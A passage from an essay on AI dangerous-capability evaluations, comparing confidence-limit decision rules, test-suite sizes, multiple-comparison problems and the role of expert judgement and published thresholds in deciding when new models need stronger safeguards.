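A developer has to decide what to do when the results are inconclusive. It could treat the new model as no more dangerous unless the lower confidence limit for the gap is above zero, or as more dangerous unless the upper limit is below a chosen margin. The table shows how often a new model would avoid extra safeguards under each rule, with a 10-point margin, a fixed cut-off, one-sided 95% limits and 30% of items passed by only one of the two models.

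| True gap (points) | Lower-limit rule, 40 items | Lower-limit rule, 186 items | Upper-limit rule, 40 items | Upper-limit rule, 186 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 31% | 80% |
| 10 | 68% | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 20% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Under the lower-limit rule, a developer benefits from a small suite. A model 10 points ahead avoids extra safeguards 68% of the time with 40 items, compared with 19% with 186. The upper-limit rule reverses the incentive, because a developer needs a large suite to show that a new model is ordinary. This reversed incentive matters most when the harm would be severe and hard to undo, since a developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard later. Samwald and colleagues endorse the precautionary principle for risks when the available data are not yet enough to assess them fully.

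With a 40-item suite, this cautious rule would impose extra safeguards on 69% of equally capable models. If almost every release triggers the rule, it no longer helps to distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones. The rule is easier to defend when the response is moderate, such as closer monitoring or a second round of testing, than when it is a refusal to release. In response to Claude Fable 5.1's stronger cyber capabilities, Anthropic took the moderate step of setting a wider safety margin for its misuse filters, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

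An upper limit also covers only the errors included in the interval. Under the EU code, the safety margin for deciding whether a risk is acceptable must also allow for other things, including evaluations that missed some of what a model can do and improvements made after the tests. If a determined attacker would get more out of A than the evaluators did, the upper limit of 33 points may be too low.

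### The case for expert judgement

Many people who assess these models would object to using a single gap in pass rates to decide which model is more dangerous. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. A pass rate on 40 short tasks may be weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish. When both models pass nearly every task, the gap will be close to zero even if one is far better at harder tasks.

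Two models with the same pass rate can also pose different risks. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz accepts the reasoning that a model about as capable as Mythos 5 should fall below the thresholds that Mythos 5 did not reach, provided someone checks whether being half the price and somewhat faster changes the answer. A cheaper model gives an attacker more attempts for the same money, which a gap in success per attempt doesn't measure.

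Mechanical rules are also harder to apply when there are many evaluations. If a developer compared two equally capable models on 20 separate suites, with a 5% false-alarm rate on each, it would get at least one false alarm 64% of the time. If it required the upper limit to be below the margin on all 20, with an 80% chance of meeting that requirement on each, it would clear the new model only about 1% of the time. Someone has to decide in advance which suites matter most, or weigh the results afterwards.

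Expert studies can show things that a pass rate cannot. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model persistently showed poor judgement, such as overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work. An expert comparing the models can consider both the larger estimated time saving and the poor plans.

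OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a more disciplined form of judgement, the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, about the risks of a system. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation is difficult. An interval for the gap could support one step in such an argument, such as the claim that a new model is no better than its predecessor at writing exploits.

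Outsiders can't easily tell when a decision based on judgement is wrong. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's decisions about marginal changes in risk "a function of vibes", though he agrees that they are right most of the time and that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the novel-weapons threshold. He objects that nobody knows what higher score would have changed the verdict. Experts who weigh the evidence without a stated standard can also shift the threshold after seeing the results, perhaps without noticing.

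A developer can reduce this freedom without losing the benefits of judgement. Before testing, it can publish the cut-off, the margin, the result that would normally trigger stronger safeguards, and the kinds of evidence that could override that result. If its experts then clear a model even though the upper limit of the confidence interval for the gap is above the margin, they have to explain which evidence persuaded them.
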